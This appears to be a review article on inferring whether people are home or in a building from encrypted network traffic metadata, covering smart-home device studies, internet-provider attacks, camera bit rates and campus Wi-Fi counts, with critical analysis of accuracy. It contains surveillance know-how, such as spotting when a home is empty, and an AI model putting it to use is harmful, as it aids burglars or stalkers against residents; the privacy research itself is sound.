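# Inferring whether people are in a building from network traffic metadata

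## How often is the verdict right, and does it hold in a home the program has not seen?

Phones, laptops and smart-home devices (connected cameras, plugs, speakers and sensors, often called the Internet of Things or IoT) send data in small units called packets. Most of them encrypt the contents, but encryption doesn't hide a packet's size, the time it was sent or its header, which carries the addresses it travels between. Metadata is everything an observer can read about traffic without decrypting it, including the strength of a radio signal.

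These patterns often depend on what people do. A motion sensor sends packets when somebody walks past, and many cameras send more data when the picture changes. A program can therefore use metadata to estimate whether a building or room has anyone in it, a task called occupancy inference. An internet provider, the owner of a building's network and a neighbour with a radio receiver could each attempt it, with different information. The program's verdict, "occupied" or "empty", is useful only if it is right more often than a guess would be.

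Few researchers have tested occupancy inference in homes where people lived as usual. *Hey IoT devices! Is anyone there?* (van Ypersele de Strihou, 2023), a master's thesis at Louvain in Belgium, did so in two flats. Four students shared one, which yielded 32 days of usable recordings. A woman lived alone in the other, with children visiting on some weekends, and it yielded 52 days. Each flat got the same six devices, which cost €137 in all: a camera, two motion sensors, two smart plugs and a thermometer. Several rooms had no device. The residents wrote down, to the minute, when nobody was home, and these notes are the ground truth, the independent record that shows whether the program was right.

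In this test, the six devices connected through a small computer that recorded every packet header, so the program had the same access to traffic as someone who already controls a machine on the home network. It had the address of each device, but no information about the floor plan, the number of residents or the contents of the packets.

The program cut time into ten-minute windows. For each window it counted each device's packets and averaged their size, then subtracted what that device normally sends when the home is empty. It skipped the subtraction for motion sensors, which send almost nothing without movement. It could also include the figures from a few earlier windows. A classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases) then used these figures to label each window "occupied" or "empty". A final rule could overturn that verdict, based on how often somebody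 had been home at the same hour on the same weekday. Testing always used a whole week that the classifier had not trained on.

The best classifier in both flats was a decision tree, which sorts windows by a series of yes-or-no threshold tests. It classified 91.7% of windows correctly in the students' flat and 83.9% in the single resident's flat.

### What guessing would have scored

Somebody was home 58.4% of the time in the students' flat and 76.0% of the time in the single resident's, so a program that ignored the traffic and always output "occupied" would be right that often. The decision tree beat that baseline by 33 percentage points in the students' flat but by only 8 in the other.

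The thesis relies on F1, a measure that obscures this problem because it gives no credit for recognising an empty home. F1 combines precision (the share of windows labelled "occupied" that really were) with recall (the share of occupied windows that the program labelled "occupied"). In the single resident's flat, the best F1 was 89.1%, but always answering "occupied" would have scored 86.4%.

In the thesis, a neural network without memory of earlier windows reached an F1 of 84.4% in the single resident's flat, but its accuracy of 74.0% was lower than that of always guessing "occupied". Its precision was 75.5%, almost exactly the base rate (the share of time somebody was home anyway), so its "occupied" verdicts carried almost no information.

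The constant guess is a weak baseline. The students went away every weekend, and nobody was ever there on a Saturday, so a calendar alone would do much better than 58.4%. Some of the classifiers had the hour and the weekday among their inputs, and the final rule also used the residents' habits. Van Ypersele de Strihou reports that the habit rule raised F1 by 17 to 25% for a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability) that worked without clock or weekday. Much of its success at night therefore came from the fact that people usually sleep at home. Adding the time of day to the same model's inputs raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 89.9%, but it then missed more absences. The thesis does not test a predictor that uses a timetable and no traffic, which would show how much the packets add.

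The scores are probably also a little too high because the settings for several classifiers came from trying combinations and judging the results on the test weeks themselves. Having only three test weeks in one flat and six in the other tends to make this bias larger.

### How often "empty" is correct

A burglar or a suspicious ex-partner cares most about the verdict "empty". The thesis does not report how often that verdict was right, but its tables allow an estimate. The logistic regression trained on the students' flat and tested on the single resident's had a recall of 74.9% and a precision of 85.9%.

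Out of 1,000 windows in the single resident's flat, about 760 were occupied and 240 empty. With that recall, the program labelled 569 of the occupied windows correctly and the other 190 or so "empty". With that precision, it also labelled 93 empty windows "occupied", which leaves 147 empty windows that it labelled correctly. So about 337 windows were labelled "empty", and 147 of those labels, or 44%, were right.

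The calculation assumes that occupancy in the test data was 76.0%, as in the whole recording. It should be, because the whole recording was the test data. The 569 and 147 correct windows in 1,000 also add up to an accuracy of 71.6%, which matches the thesis. The last two columns below come from the same arithmetic and are approximate.

| Trained on | Tested on | Classifier | Accuracy | Always "occupied" | Empty time recognised | "Empty" verdicts that were right |
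|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Students | Decision tree | 91.7% | 58.4% | 87–89% | 91–92% |
| Single resident | Single resident | Decision tree | 83.9% | 76.0% | 51–57% | 72–77% |
| Students | Single resident | Logistic regression | 71.6% | 76.0% | 61% | 44% |
| Students | Single resident | Decision tree | 70.6% | 76.0% | 56% | 42% |
| Students | Single resident | Neural network | 68.3% | 76.0% | 35% | 34% |
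| Single resident | Students | Decision tree | 75.0% | 58.4% | 50% | 83% |
| Single resident | Students | Neural network | 72.7% | 58.4% | 45% | 81% |

The rows for a classifier tested in its own flat show ranges because the thesis averages each score over several test weeks, and no single occupancy figure fits those averages exactly. Whichever value in the range is right, the best program for the single resident's flat recognised only about half of the time she was out, even though it was trained on data from that flat.

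In her flat, the transferred programs did 4 to 8 points worse than a constant guess, but they still have some use. The flat was empty in 24% of all windows and in 44% of those that the transferred logistic regression labelled "empty". Somebody choosing among many homes could use those odds, but somebody relying on an "empty" label to tell whether this particular woman is out right now would be wrong more often than right.

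Transfer in the other direction went better, largely because of base rates. Classifiers trained in a mostly occupied flat rarely output "empty", and the students' flat was empty 42% of the time, so the few "empty" verdicts were usually right. If the transferred logistic regression kept the same error rates but worked in a home that was empty 42% of the time, its "empty" verdicts would be right about 63% of the time instead of 44%. An observer cannot know which of those two situations applies without already knowing how often the residents are out.

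van Ypersele de Strihou reads the transfer results more hopefully (from the attacker's side), noting F1 scores near 80% and concluding that an attack trained in one home and used on another seems feasible. Against a constant guess that scores 86.4% in one of the two flats, the numbers support a weaker conclusion. They also come from an easy version of the problem, since both flats held identical devices, which one person had chosen and installed. The thesis itself concedes that this is not realistic.

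Programs that don't use network traffic also lose accuracy in a new home. Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)*, trained classifiers on carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity readings from one small student apartment in Stockholm. On later data from the same apartment, a logistic regression was right 84% of the time and a support vector machine (which looks for the widest boundary between the two classes) 82%. In another apartment in the same building, both fell to 71%. Their precision and recall imply that this apartment was occupied about 52% of the time, so they still did better than guessing. The two apartments had the same type of sensors and tenants of about the same age, so accuracy would presumably fall further in a stranger's house.

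### Where the errors come from

A person who stays still is the hardest to detect. One Friday in the students' flat, a resident came home at about 10:05 and worked in a bedroom, and the program misclassified several consecutive time windows that morning. When the single resident took a nap, her flat looked empty from its traffic. If no device reacts to a sleeping person, the traffic is the same as when nobody is home. Having more residents helps mainly because someone is more likely to be moving around.

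The program also misjudged some unusual absences. It missed an outing between 00:30 and 01:50, and for one window the habit rule changed a correct "empty" to "occupied" because students are normally home at that hour. When residents were unexpectedly away for a whole day, the classifiers tended to report them home in the evening and at night. Routine absences were detected well, and perfectly on Saturdays in the students' flat, so an observer would learn a household's usual timetable more reliably than departures from it.

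A program that looks back over earlier windows is slow to detect that everyone has left. van Ypersele de Strihou found that a program that looks back over four 10-minute windows tends to get the first four windows of an absence wrong, reporting the home as occupied for 40 minutes after everyone leaves. It may miss shorter absences entirely. Looking back over fewer windows shortens the lag but makes the program more likely to confuse a quiet home with an empty one.

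Traffic can also appear when nobody is home. During full days of absence, the motion sensor in one hallway sent packets in about 4% of windows, most likely false alarms, and the camera produced a small burst every half hour. A pet crossing a sensor's field of view or a lamp switching on by timer would produce the same packets as a person, and a resident who turns on a smart plug from the office also causes traffic at home. The thesis did not test pets, timers or remote control.

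Network and device failures can also cause errors, because a program that treats a lack of traffic as absence would mistake a dead sensor battery for someone leaving. Both flats had internet outages of around ten minutes, concrete walls weakened the Wi-Fi in one of them, and a motion sensor's batteries could run flat. The researcher discarded a few days for such reasons and allows that some outages went unnoticed.

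Devices also change over time. The thesis treats recognising devices from their traffic as a solved problem because published accuracies are near 100%. *Revisiting IoT Device Identification* (Kolcun, Popescu and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to doubt that. In this study, 41 smart-home devices were recorded for 27 weeks, and six classifiers were trained on nine-week stretches and tested on every week. Scores were high in the training weeks, but outside them they fell within a couple of weeks, by 12 to 21 points on average and by up to 40. Some devices, such as Amazon's speakers, update their own software, so they may stop producing the traffic a classifier was trained on. The devices sat mostly idle in a laboratory, so changes in household habits don't explain the decline. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (Baena, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 531 papers on detecting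 devices and their activity from traffic, and still finds a gap between this research and methods that are feasible to deploy in real homes.

That gap is a reason for caution about the very high scores elsewhere in this field. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026) notes that earlier work typically assumes skilled attackers, labelled training data and carefully controlled testbeds. People who perform a list of actions for a recording leave clean traces, and they rarely spend two hours reading in the one room without a sensor.

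### Scores that come from the test itself

Some high scores in traffic analysis are artefacts of how researchers divided their data. The clearest evidence concerns pre-trained models, which are trained much like language models. Researchers first train a large neural network on unlabelled traffic, for instance to fill in hidden bytes, and then on labelled examples of a specific task. Published accuracies for these models reached 98%.

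Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, rebuilt several of these tests. One task was to identify which of 120 websites a single encrypted packet belonged to. A model called ET-BERT scored 97.4% when the researchers split packets at random between training and test data, as earlier studies had done. It scored 28.0% when they kept all packets from each connection on the same side of the split.

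Each connection numbers its data starting from a random value, and later packets carry numbers close to the first. A model trained on some labelled packets from a connection can therefore recognise the rest by their numbers and repeat the label, without learning what traffic from that website looks like. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by randomising those numbers and the timestamps in the test data only, which cut accuracy to 19.5%. They also erased everything ET-BERT had learned in its practice phase and trained it again on the leaky data. It scored 97.1%, so the practice had contributed almost nothing.

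Much simpler classifiers, using header fields that network experts had picked, beat the pre-trained models on this task. They relied heavily on internet addresses, though, and their scores roughly halved without them. However, one large model, netFound, identified the website 90.8% of the time when given whole connections instead of single packets and a proper split between training and test data. *One task to rule them all* (2025) reports that models with far more parameters than they seemed to need generalised somewhat better.

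Keeping connections together is still a lenient test, because the same computers appear in both the training and test data. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter split, in which no machine that opened connections in the training data did so in the test data. The F1 scores of two pre-trained models fell from 78 and 73 to about 23 on a collection of VPN and ordinary application traffic, and from 99 to 75 on a collection that mixes normal applications with malware. In a separate experiment, moving from no shared source addresses to complete sharing raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points. The same change raised it by only about 8 points once the identifying fields were hidden, which shows that a good part of the models' apparent skill came from recognising machines.

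None of these studies concerns occupancy, but the parallel is close, because a new home is a set of machines the program has never seen. The Louvain thesis avoided the crudest leak between training and test data by holding out whole weeks. If it had shuffled its ten-minute windows at random, a test window at 10:10 would have included the figures from 10:00, which might well have been a training window. But each flat had the same devices, rooms and residents in training and test, and the same habits, which the final rule relied on. Somebody watching an unfamiliar house has no record of when it was empty, and has to take both the habits and the devices' idle behaviour from elsewhere. The 68 to 75% from the transfer tests is therefore a better guide to how accurate they would be than the 91.7%.

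### Language models and agents

There appears to be no published test of how well a language model or an AI agent infers occupancy from network traffic. In the nearest work, *An LLM-Powered AI Agent Framework for Holistic IoT Traffic Interpretation*, Worae and Mastorakis (2025) built an agent that answers network operators' questions about recorded smart-device traffic. Ordinary network tools convert the recording into logs and summaries of each connection, and the agent then searches these for evidence. They argue that a language model without such tools cannot parse a recording and tends to invent explanations. Their evaluation used 160 questions about four recordings and mostly measured how closely the wording of the answers matched reference answers, so it does not show how often an agent would be right about who is home.

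An agent with the right tools could plausibly do much of the work in a project like the Louvain thesis, such as cleaning the recordings, trying classifiers and adjusting them to a new set of devices. That would let more people attempt the inference. It would improve accuracy less, because the hardest errors come from missing information. If a woman's devices send the same packets whether she is asleep or out, analysing the packets better would not help, except perhaps by giving a better guess at her habits.

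## What can an internet provider see from the other end of the line?

A neighbour with a radio receiver can tell a household's devices apart by their MAC addresses, the identifiers that devices use on a local network, which remain readable by radio even when the contents are encrypted. But Wi-Fi encryption hides where the devices' traffic goes. An internet provider has roughly the opposite view. The home router replaces each device's local address with one that the whole household shares (network address translation), so traffic from a thermostat and a laptop reaches the provider from the same address. But the provider can see the address of the server at the other end of each connection, the port number, which hints at the type of service, and the size and time of every packet. It can collect this at all hours and for every customer, without placing a receiver near their homes.

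The provider doesn't see traffic that stays on the home's local network. In *Combining Stochastic and Deterministic Modeling of IPFIX Records*, Pashamokhtari, Okui and colleagues recorded traffic from 29 smart-home devices in a Japanese test home over three months. About 70% of the connections were between devices inside the home, and three of the devices never contacted the internet.

*Spying on the Smart Home* (Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) points out that a provider supplying the router may also be able to read the home's internal traffic, including MAC addresses. A customer can prevent this by connecting a second router behind the provider's.

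### From device to activity

Apthorpe and colleagues demonstrated a two-step attack. The observer first works out which device a stream of traffic belongs to, then infers what someone did from changes in that device's traffic rate, meaning how much data it sends and receives per unit of time.

Before a device contacts a server, it normally looks up the server's address by name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. In a laboratory home with seven devices, these lookups alone were enough to identify a sleep monitor, two cameras and an Amazon Echo speaker. The other three, all switches or plugs, looked up names that pointed only to a manufacturer or a cloud company. Encrypting the lookups would hide the names from the provider, but the provider would still see the server addresses and could often trace them back to names.

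Traffic rates can also be used to identify devices. The researchers recorded six devices for two hours and described each stretch of a few minutes by the average and spread of its traffic. A simple classifier that compared each stretch with the most similar ones identified the right device more than 95% of the time. The training and test data came from the same two hours, though, and Kolcun and colleagues later found that the accuracy of device recognition can fall within weeks.

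For the second step, the researchers plotted each device's traffic while someone used it. The sleep monitor's traffic peaked when its user turned off the light at 12:30, got up briefly at 6:30 and got up for the day at 9:15. The Belkin switch's traffic spiked each time it turned on or off, and the Echo's spiked with each question. The researchers pointed a Nest camera at a white screen on which a black square moved every two minutes, and the camera's traffic spiked with each move.

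These are single recordings without error rates, and the researchers did not measure how accurately occupancy could be inferred. The recordings do show that the signal survives both the router and the encryption. Some spikes are much better evidence of presence than others. The sleep monitor's traffic changes because someone moved in a particular bed. The Belkin switch's traffic spiked whether someone used the phone app or the button on its casing, so remote control can mislead an observer here too.

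Single-purpose devices also remove a lot of guesswork. A provider could already guess when people go to bed from their phones and computers going quiet, but Apthorpe and colleagues note that this guess fails if people go to bed at different times or a computer downloads updates overnight.

### Sensors behind a hub

Many cheap sensors reach the internet only through a hub. They connect to it by Zigbee or Z-Wave, two short-range, low-power radio standards, and the hub relays their reports over one permanently open connection to its maker's server. The internet provider therefore sees the traffic from a door sensor, a lock and a lamp as a single encrypted stream.

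Setayeshfar, Subramani and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy invasion via smart-home hub in personal area networks*, built a program called ChatterHub to separate the events again. It relies on the fact that one event produces a burst of packets close together, usually followed by a longer pause. The program finds the hub's server by the regular "ping" messages the two exchange, then splits the stream wherever the statistical pattern changes abruptly. Earlier researchers had used a fixed cut-off of 4.5 seconds, which merged separate events. ChatterHub then converts each burst into a sequence of packet sizes, and a classifier matches that sequence to a type of event.

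The researchers trained the classifiers on laboratory data and recordings from one author's home, then tested them in two other authors' homes. They report average recall and F1 of about 89%. That average owes most of its height to two classes that have no bearing on presence: the hub's own pings and bursts that matched no logged event. The F1 scores of the four classifiers they compared were:

| Type of event | F1 |
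|---|---|
| Hub's "ping" | 98–99% |
| Burst with no logged event | 88–93% |
| Door or window opened or closed ("status" report) | 70–84% |
| Door or window opened or closed ("contact" report) | 49–56% |
| Motion | 14–31% |
| Lock | 25–28% |

Motion events are the most useful for inferring occupancy, but the best classifier caught only 41% of them. Its F1 score of 31% implies that about a quarter of its motion labels were correct. Missed events are a smaller problem than false alarms, because a person at home triggers the sensor repeatedly. If each event has an independent 41% chance of detection, the classifier has a 93% chance of catching at least one of five. Some of the false alarms probably come from other traffic, such as temperature reports, which would continue in an empty home.

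The results for locks vary too much to summarize in one number. In a separate trial, ChatterHub detected 32 of 34 lock events with no false alarms, and it reported none in a set-up without a lock. Over a five-day period, it reported lock events at about 11 a.m. and 11 p.m. on several days, which gives a fair idea of someone's daily schedule.

### Splitting a VPN stream

A virtual private network (VPN) hides some of this information from the provider. The router encrypts every packet again and sends them all to one VPN server, which forwards them. The provider then sees a single stream between the home and that server, with no lookups, destinations or separate connections. The VPN company can see those details instead.

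The provider can still see packet sizes and times. Apthorpe and colleagues list three situations in which these are enough to pick out one device's traffic. A home may have only one smart device, so all the traffic in the stream belongs to it. Several devices may be active at different times, such as a door lock by day and a sleep monitor at night. Or one device, such as a camera sending live video, may send much more traffic than the others.

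Li, Yu and colleagues, in *TrafficSpy*, try to split the stream in the general case. They borrow from research on electricity meters, which estimates how much each appliance uses from the reading for the whole house. If Xᵢₜ is the traffic of device i at time t, the provider can measure only the total:

Yₜ = X₁ₜ + X₂ₜ + … + Xₙₜ + noise

Many combinations could add up to the same total, so the program needs assumptions about how devices behave, which it gets from a factorial hidden Markov model. An ordinary hidden Markov model describes something that moves between states we can't observe directly. The probability of the next state depends only on the present one, and each state produces a measurable output. Here the states are levels of traffic, and the researchers found three (background, medium and high) by clustering recordings of individual devices.

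"Factorial" means that every device has its own chain of states, and the chains run side by side. The probability that the whole home moves from one combination of states to the next is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁) = P(S¹ₜ | S¹ₜ₋₁) × P(S²ₜ | S²ₜ₋₁) × … × P(Sⁿₜ | Sⁿₜ₋₁)

The expected total at any moment is the sum of the devices' current levels, and the measured totals follow a bell curve around that sum. The program searches for the sequence of states that best fits the recorded totals.

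If the total rises by 5 KB/s for ten seconds, the cause could be a speaker answering a question, or a small camera upload that coincides with a plug switching on. The model gives the second explanation a lower probability because it needs two unusual changes at once. With 22 devices at three levels each, there are about 31 billion combinations at every time step. Exact calculation requires too much computation as homes add devices, so the researchers solve an approximate version that relaxes the requirement for each device to be in exactly one state.

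The product rule assumes that devices change independently. A person walking down a hallway may set off a motion sensor, a lamp and a camera within seconds, so the assumption is weakest when people are at home and moving around.

Li and colleagues describe their data as 105 days from three homes, but the details in the paper cover one townhouse, where three people used 22 devices behind a VPN router for 105 days, and a public dataset with 20.5 days of traffic from another 22 devices. On the separated traffic, the program's occupancy predictions reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636. This measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. Correct predictions of "empty" raise the score.

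The tables in the Louvain thesis imply that the best program scored about 0.83 in the students' flat and 0.53 in the single resident's. Those programs had each device's traffic already separated, so 0.636 from a merged stream is respectable. In a home occupied 76% of the time, and with equal error rates in both directions, a score of 0.636 would mean that about 85% of all predictions, and about 64% of "empty" predictions, are correct.

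There are reasons to trust the figure less than that. The researchers logged activities in their own recordings, but for public data they used a script that labelled activities from spikes in the traffic, so the ground truth there depends partly on the same traffic the program analyses. They do not say which data the occupancy score comes from. In their most striking result, the score for recognising activities rose from 0.47 to 0.91 as they let the attacker calibrate on a growing share of the test data, up to all of it.

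The model also leaves out laptops and televisions. Malone, Nolan and Zhang's *Internet Engagement in the Remote Work Era* covers 7,017 households served by a North American provider and reports that the average home downloaded 340 GB a month by April 2022. That averages about 130 KB/s, while the six devices in TrafficSpy's example recording together stay below about 8 KB/s. Uploads are better for detecting such devices because homes uploaded only 28 GB a month on average, or about 11 KB/s, and sensors and cameras mostly send data.

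### Cameras

Consecutive frames of video are mostly identical, so a camera saves data by encoding mainly what has changed. Video of an empty room takes little data. When a person crosses the room, much of each frame changes and the camera sends more. Many cameras use variable bit rate encoding, which lets the data rate rise and fall with the content. Encryption hides the picture, but the internet provider can still see how much data the camera sends.

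Cheng, Ji and colleagues, in *HomeSpy*, turned this into a phone app that captures a camera's Wi-Fi traffic from outside the home. The app keeps a running total of how far the bit rate rₙ exceeds its expected level wₙ:

Uₙ = max(0, Uₙ₋₁ + rₙ − wₙ)

A brief flicker adds little to the total, which never falls below zero. Once the total passes a threshold, the app reports that somebody is home. The researchers tested three cameras in one flat, with the phone three metres outside. For each camera, they ran 30 trials with volunteers walking around for 15 seconds and 30 with the flat empty. The app was right 97.2% of the time. *User Presence Inference via Encrypted Traffic of Wireless Camera in Smart Homes* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) reports the same percentage for 20 cameras.

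Both studies captured the traffic by radio, but a provider can see the bit rate of an upload equally well on its line. The HomeSpy trials tested whether the app detected movement. When volunteers only waved their hands, the app detected them 60% of the time, so camera traffic does not reliably reveal people who keep still.

Many cameras also send nothing for most of the day. *Your Privilege Gives Your Privacy Away*, by Li, Li and colleagues, studied one week of logs from a large Chinese camera service, covering 211,000 users and 15.4 million video streams. The logs came from the camera company, but a provider could gather the same kind of information: times, volumes and the average bit rate of each 30-second segment. A camera on this service uploaded video when its owner opened the live view or, for paying customers, when it detected movement.

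An upload triggered by movement suggests that somebody is in the building, but an upload for live viewing can suggest that nobody is, because people often open the live view to check on a place they have left. About 30% of the users in this part of the analysis never watched from the network where the camera stood. An observer who treated every surge in uploads as a sign of occupancy would therefore count some empty buildings as occupied.

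Li and colleagues told the two types apart with a simple test for an unusually high peak in traffic. A movement clip produces this peak because it starts with a few seconds of video from before the movement, which the camera sends in one burst. The test made no errors in a small controlled experiment.

The researchers then asked whether an observer could predict movement uploads in advance. Only 17.4% of the paying users they examined had a strongly regular daily pattern. For the 9,912 paying users whose cameras uploaded movement clips every day, they fitted a model to four days of data and forecast the next three days hour by hour. They report hit rates of up to 75%, about three times the figure for live streams. They define the hit rate as the share of hours predicted correctly, but that would make the live-stream forecasts right only about 25% of the time, far worse than random guessing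 on a yes-or-no question, so the score probably measures something narrower.

No one checked these forecasts against who was actually at home. The logs do not distinguish homes from shops, and the researchers suspect that some of the heaviest users of live video are businesses. About 40% of paying customers uploaded no motion clips all week, so a lack of uploads is weak evidence about whether anyone was home.

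### What ordinary records allow

ChatterHub needs the size of every packet, and the other attacks need traffic rates at fairly fine intervals. Providers routinely keep something coarser, called flow records: short summaries of each connection, with its endpoints, byte and packet counts, and times. Apthorpe and colleagues find the possibility of inference from these records especially worrying, because a provider would not have to collect anything new. (US rules that would have limited such use, approved in October 2016, never took effect.)

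Pashamokhtari and colleagues tested how well flow records can identify the devices in a home. They trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on records from January to mid-March 2020 and tested it on records from late March and April. Its accuracy, averaged over 26 types of device, was 82%. Accuracy rose to 96% when the researchers discarded low-confidence predictions, but this also removed 26% of the correct ones. The model still misclassified one smart plug as an outdoor camera most of the time, because the plug's traffic had changed since training.

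Identifying devices this way does not by itself show whether anyone is home. In January and March, people used the devices at least twice a week. In April, because of the pandemic, the devices ran with nobody using them. The researchers calculated a daily score for how closely each device's recognised connections matched its usual number, and on average that score stayed high throughout. The absence of users therefore barely showed in the records, although those users had never been very active. A Sony television opened about 5,600 connections on a typical day of the test period. A Nokia bathroom scale made only 111 in three months, but it connected only when somebody used it, so one connection from the scale is better evidence that somebody is home than a day's worth from the television.

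Across a whole population, total traffic volume rises when more people are home. Stay-at-home orders in March 2020 came close to an experiment because they forced many people to be home at once. Malone and colleagues found that average use rose 53%, from 7.5 GB on a Thursday early that month to 11.5 GB on Thursday 26 March. Use had already begun to climb one to two weeks before the orders, when many people were staying in voluntarily.

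Traffic from a single home is more erratic than an average over thousands of homes. A console may download a large game, which can exceed 11.5 GB, while everyone is out. Malone and colleagues counted the five-minute intervals in which a household used the internet, which came to 13.3 hours a day by April 2022, but they warn that such activity does not guarantee that anybody is present. Conversely, somebody at home may be using a phone on the mobile network, which leaves no trace on the household's line.

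The provider's equipment in that study also sorted the traffic into 2,039 applications and protocols, so the provider could have excluded software updates and backups and kept video calls and web browsing. It could not tell which device produced the traffic. The study did not use the records to infer occupancy, but this sorting would probably help more than any analysis of total volume.

Counting connections instead of bytes would include a lot of background activity. Yu, Koch and colleagues (2025) collected traffic from about 1,000 university-owned apartments in New York for *Internet Service Usage and Delivery As Seen From a Residential Network*. Apple's iCloud accounted for half as much data as YouTube but three times as much connection time. Devices keep such connections open even when nobody is using them. Some may belong to a phone that goes out with its owner and others to a tablet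 that stays at home, but the provider sees the same household address for both.

None of these studies tested occupancy inference on a provider's own customers, and researchers have little chance to do so because providers treat household traffic as proprietary. A provider would have months or years of records for the same home, an advantage over the programs tested so far. Those records should make a two-week holiday fairly easy to spot, since video calls and browsing would stop for days while background traffic continued. A half-hour trip to the shops would probably be hard to distinguish from a half hour when someone was home but not using the internet.

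## What can the owner of a building's network tell about the people inside?

The owner of an office, campus or hotel network can see a separate address for every phone and laptop, whereas an internet provider sees a home as a single address. Large buildings also have many Wi-Fi access points, the radio units on ceilings and walls that devices connect to, so the owner can see roughly where each device is. If people log in with a personal account, the owner also knows whose device it is.

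### What the log contains

When a device joins, or "associates" with, an access point, the network records the event. *Empirical Characterization of Mobility of Multi-Device Internet Users* (2020) describes the association log of a campus with 5,104 access points in 156 buildings. Each entry contains the time, the type of event (such as joining, leaving or logging in), the device's MAC address and the access point.

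The University of New South Wales in Sydney keeps a fuller log, which *Modeling Classroom Occupancy using Data of WiFi Infrastructure in a University Campus* (Mohottige, Habibi Gharakheili and colleagues, 2021) used to count students. The log also records the user's identifier, the length of each session, the bytes sent and received, and the signal strength. In a sample from July 2017, one user has sessions on two devices, from 10:40 to 11:15 and from 10:55 to 11:20. At 11:00, a count of devices would include this person twice, while a count of accounts would include them once.

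Arrivals are easier to time than departures. A phone has to contact the network to join it, but it often leaves by going out of range. At the University of California, San Diego, the network closed a session only after 1,000 seconds of silence, about 17 minutes, and until then the log still showed the person as present.

### From devices to people

People who carry both a phone and a laptop inflate a network's headcount, and people who use mobile data or switch Wi-Fi off lower it. Phones also turn their radios off to save power while nobody is using them. Signals pass through walls, so a network may count somebody in the corridor as being in the room, or somebody in the room as being outside. In one Sydney lecture theatre, the second-largest group of students was connected to an access point outside the back door, probably because they had joined it on their way in.

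In the Sydney study, about 18% of students in a class never connected to the Wi-Fi. Those who did had 1.47 devices each on average, and bystanders had 1.08.

Suppose 100 students are in a room and 30 people in the corridor connect to the room's access points. The 82 students who use the Wi-Fi bring about 121 devices and the people in the corridor about 32, so the log lists 153 devices. Dividing by 1.47 devices per person, and then by 0.82 to allow for people who never connect, gives an estimate of 127 people, 27 more than are in the room.

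If only 20 students turn up and the corridor is as busy as before, the log shows about 56 devices, and the same calculation gives 47 people. The estimate is again 27 too high, but it is now more than double the true number. A fixed ratio of devices to people therefore works worst in nearly empty rooms, and it would still give an estimate of 27 people for an empty one.

### A test in lecture theatres

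Mohottige and colleagues collected logs from 70 access points around seven lecture theatres over two semesters, covering 2,700 classes. To work out which access points served which room, they first calculated what share of a class's connections each access point carried, and what share of the access point's own connections came from that class. A clustering algorithm then separated the access points in or near the room from the rest, correctly identifying about 85% of the nearby ones.

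A classifier then sorted the users into occupants and bystanders. The most useful clue was the share of the class each person spent connected, which averaged 68% for occupants and 27% for bystanders. Other clues included how late a person first appeared and how long they stayed connected outside class hours. The classifier recognised 85% of occupants and 83% of bystanders. Finally, a linear regression scaled up the count to allow for people missing from the log.

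In the example above, the classifier would keep about 70 of the 82 connected students and wrongly count 5 bystanders as students, giving 75. The regression would then multiply that by about 1.34 to reach 100. In the class of 20, the same steps give about 25 people instead of 47, because the classifier removes most of the people in the corridor.

| Method | Reported error |
|---|---|
| Count every user account | 26.3% |
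| Count only enrolled students | 24.1% |
| Classifier alone | 20.2% |
| Classifier and regression | 13.1% |
| Infrared beams across the doorways | 13.0% |

The Wi-Fi method did as well as dedicated sensors, but both were less accurate than the percentages suggest. The formula printed in the study divides each error by the sum of the estimate and the true count, not by the true count alone. For a class of 100, estimates of 130 and 77 would both count as errors of 13%.

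This accuracy is still good enough to be useful to a university. One class had 247 enrolled students but only 81 in the room, so it could have used a much smaller theatre. The method needs a timetable and class lists, though, and the researchers acknowledge that it would not work in open or social spaces. They also group all classes of up to 100 people, where the error averaged 13.8%, so the results show little about how accurate the method is in nearly empty rooms.

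A network's owner can see some patterns without any user data. *Privacy-preserving classifiers recognize shared mobility behaviours from WiFi network imperfect data* (Manzanilla-Salazar and Sansò, 2018) describes a program that used only the number of devices on each access point on two floors of Polytechnique Montréal. It recognised breaks between classes with 93.7% accuracy and the ends of classes with 83.3%. Breaks fill ten minutes of each hour there, so a program that always answered "no break" would be right about 83% of the time, unless the researchers balanced their test data.

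### Counting from traffic

A network's owner can also count people from the traffic itself, which includes traffic from wired computers. In *Using AI/ML to gain situational understanding from passive network observations* (2019), IBM researchers Verma and Calo describe a system that monitors packets just before they leave a building through its firewall, without needing to decrypt them. The server that assigns local addresses records which machine held each address and when, and many companies also keep a register of who owns each laptop. Combining the two lets the system count owners instead of devices.

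The system also estimates what each device is used for. A handheld tablet suggests that someone is present, but the same model may be built into a printer as its control panel.

Verma and Calo argue that this can give an accurate count because everyone in the building will be using the network. They ran the software on the network of an IBM building in Yorktown, which produced about 8 GB of data a day, but they report no test of that claim. In the Sydney study, 18% of students never joined the Wi-Fi, which is a reason to doubt that everyone uses the network, at least in places where people don't work at a computer.

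### Heating and cooling

The best argument for these counts is that they could save energy. Das, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings*, put buildings at about 40% of primary energy use in the United States. Many buildings heat, cool and ventilate empty rooms on a fixed timetable. Motion sensors would help, but they miss people who sit still, and they cost money to install. Balaji, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Sentinel*, estimated that simple wireless motion sensors would cost over $120,000 for a single five-floor building in San Diego.

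Sentinel used that building's existing Wi-Fi instead. Balaji and colleagues assumed that nobody sits in a colleague's office unless the colleague is there too. They linked each person's phone to that person's office, and each office to the nearby access points. When the phone joined one of those access points, the system treated the office as occupied. It treated corridors, meeting rooms and other shared spaces as always occupied, because anyone might be in them.

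The system identified each person's phone as the device with the most login requests, since a phone moves from one access point to the next with its owner. This was correct for 40 of the 44 people the researchers checked. Sleeping Mac computers sometimes caused errors by reconnecting all weekend in an empty office.

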